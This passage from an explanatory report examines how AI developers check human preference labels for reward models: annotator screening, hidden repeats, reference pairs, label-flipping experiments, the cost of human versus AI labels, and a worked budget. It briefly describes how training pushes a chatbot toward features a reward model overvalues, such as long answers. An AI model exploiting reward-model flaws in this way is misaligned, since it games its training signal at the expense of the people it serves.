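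Meta applied the same checks to groups of 500 annotators who shared a country and language. A group could start the real work only when its members passed at least 85% of their attention tests and at least 85% of the explanations were of medium or high quality.

These thresholds are less strict than they sound. Each annotator did ten training tasks and saw about one attention test on average. If the platform assigned the tests at random, only about a quarter of annotators would have seen two or more, and the rest could not have failed twice during training. The group threshold also leaves some room for carelessness. Someone who picks a response at random passes a quarter of the tests, so if 100 of the 500 people clicked at random and everyone else passed, the group would still reach 85%. The tests also can't show whether a person notices subtle differences, because a recipe is easy to tell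 apart from a science essay.

Developers have tested raters on questions with known answers before. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, describes 5 to 10 handwritten practice tasks, followed by comprehension checks on which raters had to score at least 75%. Agreement on the best of three responses was still only 67%. When raters are asked which response they like, such disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

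In the main phase of Community Alignment, annotators started with prompts that Meta supplied and then wrote their own. They held conversations of two to four turns and chose among four responses at each turn. Meta asked them to explain 28% of their choices in this phase in writing. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied their text or seemed to use AI to write it. In total, it removed more than 350 annotators for failing several checks.

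Meta also controlled which responses annotators chose from. Four responses written separately by an ordinary chatbot tend to express similar values, so Meta had one model write several responses together and told it to represent diverse values. In a separate test of the method on everyday prompts, the share of four-response sets with at least one response reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. In the first turn, Meta added one ordinary response to three of these varied ones. If the ordinary response always appeared in the same place, its position could explain part of its appeal.

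One quality check also excluded people in Brazil, France, India and Italy who knew no English, because annotators had to write their reasons in English for auditors to read. Annotators over 55 often needed help with the software by video call. Meta had hoped the annotators would match the people who use AI in each country, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected a group of 2,215 people for researchers who need a fairer sample. They balanced this group by age, gender and ethnicity but could not balance it by education.

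### Controls that outsiders cannot see

A paper may not mention every control used in collecting its labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference partly to quality control that filtered out under-performing annotators, but they don't explain how Scale AI and Translated identified those annotators. The suppliers may well have used hidden repeats or pairs with known answers. NVIDIA could only guess whether Scale AI had trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, so even the buyer of the labels may not know how the supplier prepared its annotators.

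Fields missing from a published dataset may still exist in private records. A supplier has to know who did each task to pay them, and its software probably logs the time. Developers may leave these details out to protect annotators' privacy, especially when the conversations concern religion or politics. PRISM and CoVal replace real identities with random codes, which lets researchers group each person's answers without learning who they are. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some privacy risk remains.

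The largest collections are not in the table. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to label data, directly or through suppliers. Chalkidis found that the major developers publish little about how they select and train these specialists. CoVal is a limited exception. OpenAI describes it as a preliminary project to try out new ways of asking for people's views, and its 18,384 assessments reveal little about how the company collects its other labels.

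Commercial practice could be better or worse than the published record. A company that spends millions on labels has a strong reason to check them and can afford more repeats than a research team. But it also has deadlines, and no reviewer asks it to justify its methods. Readers therefore cannot use the table to estimate how many AI companies use hidden repeats or control charts. An estimate would require suppliers' contracts, instructions and logs, which a developer can demand as a condition of purchase but an outside researcher usually cannot.

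## Choosing which controls to pay for

A developer that can write controls into a supplier's contract still has to decide which ones are worth the money. Every hidden repeat or reference pair uses a label that could have gone to a new pair, so a control has to improve the reward model or reveal a fault the developer can fix.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the experiment with undetected swaps, also tested how many wrong labels it takes to harm a reward model. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF and exchanged the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version and tested them on 8,552 other pairs.

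The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance level only at 50%. The reward margin, the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses, shrank much faster. In the smaller model it halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and in the larger one when 32.6% were.

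The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this pattern. If 75% of annotators prefer the brief egg response, its score advantage is 1.10. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the brief response wins

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

of the comparisons, and its advantage falls to ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The reward model still ranks it first, so its accuracy on this pair does not change.

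A smaller margin is therefore not necessarily a problem, because halving every score keeps the responses in the same order. However, some of Wu's models also changed the order. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model disagreed with its counterpart trained on unflipped labels on 11% of test pairs, although its accuracy had hardly changed.

To test how corrupted labels affect a chatbot's answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored the selected responses with the clean reward model. The gain from selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, as expected, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. The clean reward model is an imperfect standard, since people might have preferred some of the responses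 it scored lower.

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing which ones by margin. Flipping the labels on the pairs with the widest margins left the signal largely intact, while flipping those on the pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. The smaller model changed its choice on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

Wu considers this the more realistic case because people are least certain about close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also describes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas a tired annotator who guesses on close pairs still gets about half of them right. The experiment is a better guide to the effects of a shared bias that pushes most annotators towards the worse response on close pairs.

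Corruption also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% were flipped. A developer who checks only pairwise accuracy could miss this. Wu's statistical tests detected even 10% corruption, but they need a reward model trained on labels known to be clean, which most developers do not have. Bad labels are easier to catch while annotators are still producing them.

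### What human guidance added at Skywork

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to improve preference labels. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, most of them written and labelled by AI, and used people and AI judges to decide which labels to keep, reverse or discard.

One of their experiments compared three ways for people to check labels. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model's average score on standard tests.

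| How the annotators worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Read the conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also saw notes on what a good answer to that prompt needs | 72.1 |
| Also followed detailed rules and used search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Before checking, the reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from reading alone may be chance. The 3.2-point gain is much harder to explain by chance. It supports the practice of descriptive panels, which give judges definitions and reference samples before asking them to judge.

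AI judges without human examples added only 0.1 points in a similar test. In a longer comparison over eight rounds of data collection, filtering by AI alone scored 74.2, while filtering guided by human labels scored 79.0. Reversing the rejected labels and adding those pairs back raised the score to 83.0.

A model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did no better than the one trained on the initial small dataset. But with 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the collection, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

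These results are stronger evidence for labelling that checks facts and instructions than for labelling that measures taste. About three-quarters of the pairs had a fairly objective answer, and annotators followed written criteria instead of their own preferences. The researchers acknowledge that this may under-represent minority preferences. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, did the labelling, so a large supplier may not get the same gains.

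Liu, Zeng and colleagues also report that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn superficial patterns, such as text format. The opposing labels may cancel out, leaving a weak habit that both groups of annotators share, such as choosing the response with tidier headings. Writing down which preference each pair should express helped avoid the problem. The researchers left these findings out of their main results because they had not studied them enough, so the findings justify testing for the problem but don't prove that it is common.

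### The case for buying more labels

Other experiments suggest that developers can tolerate many random mistakes. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in four preference datasets and found reward models fairly robust on all four. According to Wu, the models remained robust with up to 30–40% of labels flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which is milder than flipping because a random label is often right. Accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. It also found almost no loss when annotators' grades were systematically too strong or too weak, so developers have little reason to spend much on making two suppliers use "much better" in exactly the same way.

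More labels can make up for random mistakes. If a share f of labels is flipped, the signal from a close pair shrinks to 1 − 2f of its size, and the number of labels needed for the same precision grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2f)²

With 20% of labels flipped, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels as with none flipped. The extra labels are expensive from human annotators but cost very little from an AI judge. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human preference label costs $1.30 and an AI-generated pair with its label costs about $0.01, a ratio of about 130 to 1. By the same formula, if annotators pick the better response 75% of the time and all errors are random, an AI judge that is right only 52% of the time gives equal value for money.

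Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on human or AI data of equal cost. On general helpfulness, most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. Human labels from HelpSteer3 had little effect at up to $1,000, which bought only 769 of them. At $13,000, they beat the best AI result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never matched AI data. Splitting the money between the two sources generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

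The comparison probably favours AI data somewhat. An AI judge decided which trained model gave better answers, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the AI that labelled the training data. The judge agreed with the two researchers who checked it about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task. The human and AI datasets also contained different prompts and responses, so the experiment compares whole datasets rather than labels alone. Even so, a developer with $500 and no special requirements should probably start with AI labels.

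Many training tasks need no preference labels. Software can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, and developers now use such checks for much of their training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with a model's most common wrong answer. In most settings, results with up to 30% of answers wrong stayed close to those from clean data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reported greater harm from noise. On hard competition mathematics, models trained on noisy data began to collapse after 400 steps, while training on clean data kept improving results. Five refined training algorithms did not help. The difference between the studies may be partly because the second included a 50% error rate, which is above the level that most models in the first tolerated.

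### Errors that do not average out

The argument for collecting more labels depends on mistakes being random. Suppose annotators give 10% of their labels to the longer response without considering its quality. Between equally good responses, the longer one then wins 55% of the time instead of 50%. Going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 cuts the standard error of that figure from 1.6 points to 0.16, but leaves the 5-point bias unchanged.

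Existing reward models show biases of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of people, reward models and AI judges for responses altered to be longer, vaguer, more structured or fuller of jargon. Reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, and much less on structure. AI judges differed most on length and vagueness. Replacing people with AI judges therefore removes some biases but introduces others, which averaging many verdicts from one AI judge will not reveal.

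Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Adding more annotators would not remove this bias. To address the objection about cost, the researchers suggest repeating only small subsets of items, though they say nobody knows the minimum that would improve the data. They also expect human judgement to remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even if checkable tasks, such as writing programs that must pass tests, take over elsewhere. People still have to judge whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, for example, because no test can show that.

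Developers can repair some errors after collection. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) scored how strongly the data supported each label, then reversed the weakest 20%, which improved the reward model. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 20–25% of labels that conflicted with its model's predictions, and chatbots trained on the result improved more. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) changed the training formula to allow for flipped labels and lost less accuracy as the number of flipped labels grew. These methods are cheap, but they depend on a model to detect bad labels. If most annotators share a bias, the model will learn it and may reverse the labels of the few who don't share it.

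### Where the comparison with tasting breaks down

Some tasting controls solve problems that don't arise with text. A response leaves no aftertaste and can be reread, so annotators don't need crackers or elaborate serving orders. The limit of four olive oils per session also has no obvious equivalent for reading, so developers have to find their own session limit.

The largest difference from tasting panels is that almost every pair in preference labelling is new, so one label per pair usually makes sense. A brewery may collect 500 judgements on two beers, so each careless answer affects the result. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so one wrong label has very little influence, and a pattern that runs through many labels matters far more. Food laboratories have good reason to test each judge thoroughly, but a developer should first look for habits that all its labellers share,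 and then for individuals who label an unusually large share of the pairs.

In one respect, developers need controls more than food companies do. A brewery sells one of the recipes that people tasted, whereas a developer trains a chatbot to produce new responses that a reward model scores highly. This training pushes the chatbot toward any feature that the reward model overvalues. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes this stage as amplifying labelling errors. For example, if annotators mildly prefer long answers, the chatbot can end up never giving short ones.

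### A budget of 10,000 judgements

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 judgements from 50 annotators over five weeks. At $1.30 each, the judgements cost $13,000. The developer uses 88% of them for new pairs and the rest for controls. If the judgements are independent, the team's figure should fall within the margin in the last column 95% of the time.

| Use | Judgements | Per annotator | What the team's answers show | Margin |
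|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 8,800 | 176 | Training labels, and how often people choose the first response | ±1 point |
| Hidden repeats in reversed order | 500 | 10 | How often people repeat their choice, here 70% | ±4 points |
| Reference pairs | 500 | 10 | How often people find a planted flaw, here 90% | ±3 points |
| Identical pairs | 200 | 4 | How often people name a winner without a real difference, here 70% | ±6 points |

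The margin for the repeats comes from the standard error

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.020

which the developer doubles to get 4 points. The margin would grow to about 5.5 points if repeats by the same annotator had a correlation of 0.1.

For one annotator with ten repeats, the same formula gives a standard error of about 14 points, which is too large to judge anyone by. If all 50 annotators truly repeat 70% of their choices, seven or eight of them will still score 5 out of 10 or less by chance. Dismissing them would mean losing annotators as consistent as the rest.

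Reference pairs are better for finding careless annotators if the flaw is clear. The next table shows how often an annotator would get 6 or fewer out of 10 right.

| Test | Ordinary annotator | Annotator who clicks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats | 35% | 83% |
| Reference pairs with a clear flaw | 1% | 83% |

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend hidden repeats rather than expert checks, because people can disagree with an expert and still be careful. They calculate that comparing an annotator's labels with the best possible expert judgement would often take 100 to 500 labels per person. Far fewer were enough in one of their four datasets, where preferences were mostly clear. Reference pairs with planted flaws resemble that dataset, so they should also need far fewer checks than ordinary pairs.

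Their formula also shows how hard it is to interpret repeats. If an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, the chance of the same answer twice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how unsettled the annotator's careful judgements are. With 70% agreement and perfectly settled preferences, only 40% of the labels would be careful. If δ is 0.5, the figure is 80%. Nothing in the repeats alone separates these cases.

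The developer can also use the reference pairs to make a control chart. If 100 of them are rotated among the annotators, each person judges two a week. When the normal success rate is 90%, a weekly rate below 81% suggests that something has changed.

Of each annotator's four identical pairs, one can show the same response twice, as an attention check, and the other three can each show two responses from the same model. That leaves 150 pairs for estimating how often people name a winner, and widens the margin of error to about 7 percentage points.

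The controls use 12% of the budget, or $1,560. For a figure such as a new model's share of wins, using 8,800 pairs instead of 10,000 widens the margin from 0.98 to 1.04 points. To work out how much the labels must improve to repay this, let a be the share of labels that pick the better response, and suppose it would be 75% without controls. The two plans are equally informative when

8,800 × (2a − 1)² = 10,000 × (2 × 0.75 − 1)²

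which gives an a of 76.7%. The controls therefore pay for themselves if they help the developer raise accuracy by less than two points. They will not do so if nobody looks at the results until the project is over.

### Which controls to buy first

The first table ranks controls that researchers have tested on AI text or preference data, starting with those that offer the most evidence relative to their cost.

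| Control | Cost | Evidence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the order; record it with the annotator and time | Almost nothing | Strong for AI judges; people show little bias on clear pairs | One model's responses come first much more than half the time |
| Offer "no preference" and keep the ties | Almost nothing | One training experiment, with ties from automatic scores | The tie rate jumps when the form or supplier changes |
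| Give criteria for each prompt and tools for checking facts | Extra minutes per label | A gain of 3.2 points at one company | Annotators accept errors planted in the tool's answers |
| Reference pairs | 5% of the budget | Good at finding carelessness; effect on reward models unknown | Everyone scores 100%, or answers them faster than other pairs |
| Hidden repeats | 5% of the budget | Reveal unstable ratings; effect on reward models unknown | Agreement is much higher after a day than after a week, so people are remembering |
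| Screening test | 14 to 18 pairs per candidate | Mixed; screened labelers at OpenAI agreed no more than others | Screening scores do not predict later scores on reference pairs |

The controls in the second table rest mainly on tasting research, with little or no direct evidence from preference labelling.

| Control | Cost | Evidence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up pairs | A few minutes per session | Some food studies | The first real pairs still get different answers from later ones |
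| Identical pairs | 2% of the budget | Strong for food | Annotators spot every copy within seconds |
| Session limits | Slower delivery | Standard for food; weak and conflicting for annotators | Scores on reference pairs still fall late in the session |
| Separate users for questions of liking | A second group of people | Long-standing practice, with some experiments behind it | Users start to justify their choices in the guidelines' words |
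| Long training with reference examples | Hours or weeks per person | Standard for descriptive panels | Annotators agree more but find no more planted flaws |

A developer with little money should buy the first two controls in the upper table and a small set of reference pairs. If it trains on questions of fact, it should add the checking tools next. If its product depends on tone or style, it should probably pay for a separate group of users instead, because making analysts more accurate doesn't show what users like. The evidence for using a separate group comes from food, however.

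Tools that ask annotators to check an AI's suggestions need the closest supervision. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more errors than those who only had to mark it. People sceptical of AI found more errors than those who favoured it. A labelling form should therefore make disagreeing with the AI as easy as agreeing, and a manager should plant some wrong suggestions to see whether annotators catch them.

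Paying for good results is less certain to help. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single payment for passing a threshold. But performance bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A bonus for consistency on hidden repeats could do harm, because the easiest way to earn it is to follow a simple rule, such as choosing the longer response.

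Nobody has yet published an experiment that shows whether the full set of controls is worth its cost. A developer could run one by spending $13,000 on 10,000 plain labels and another $13,000 as budgeted above, acting on the warnings as they appear, then training a reward model on each set of labels. The developer would then compare how well the two models predict new users' choices on new pairs. If the models disagreed on 15% of those pairs, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy would take about 3,000 pairs.
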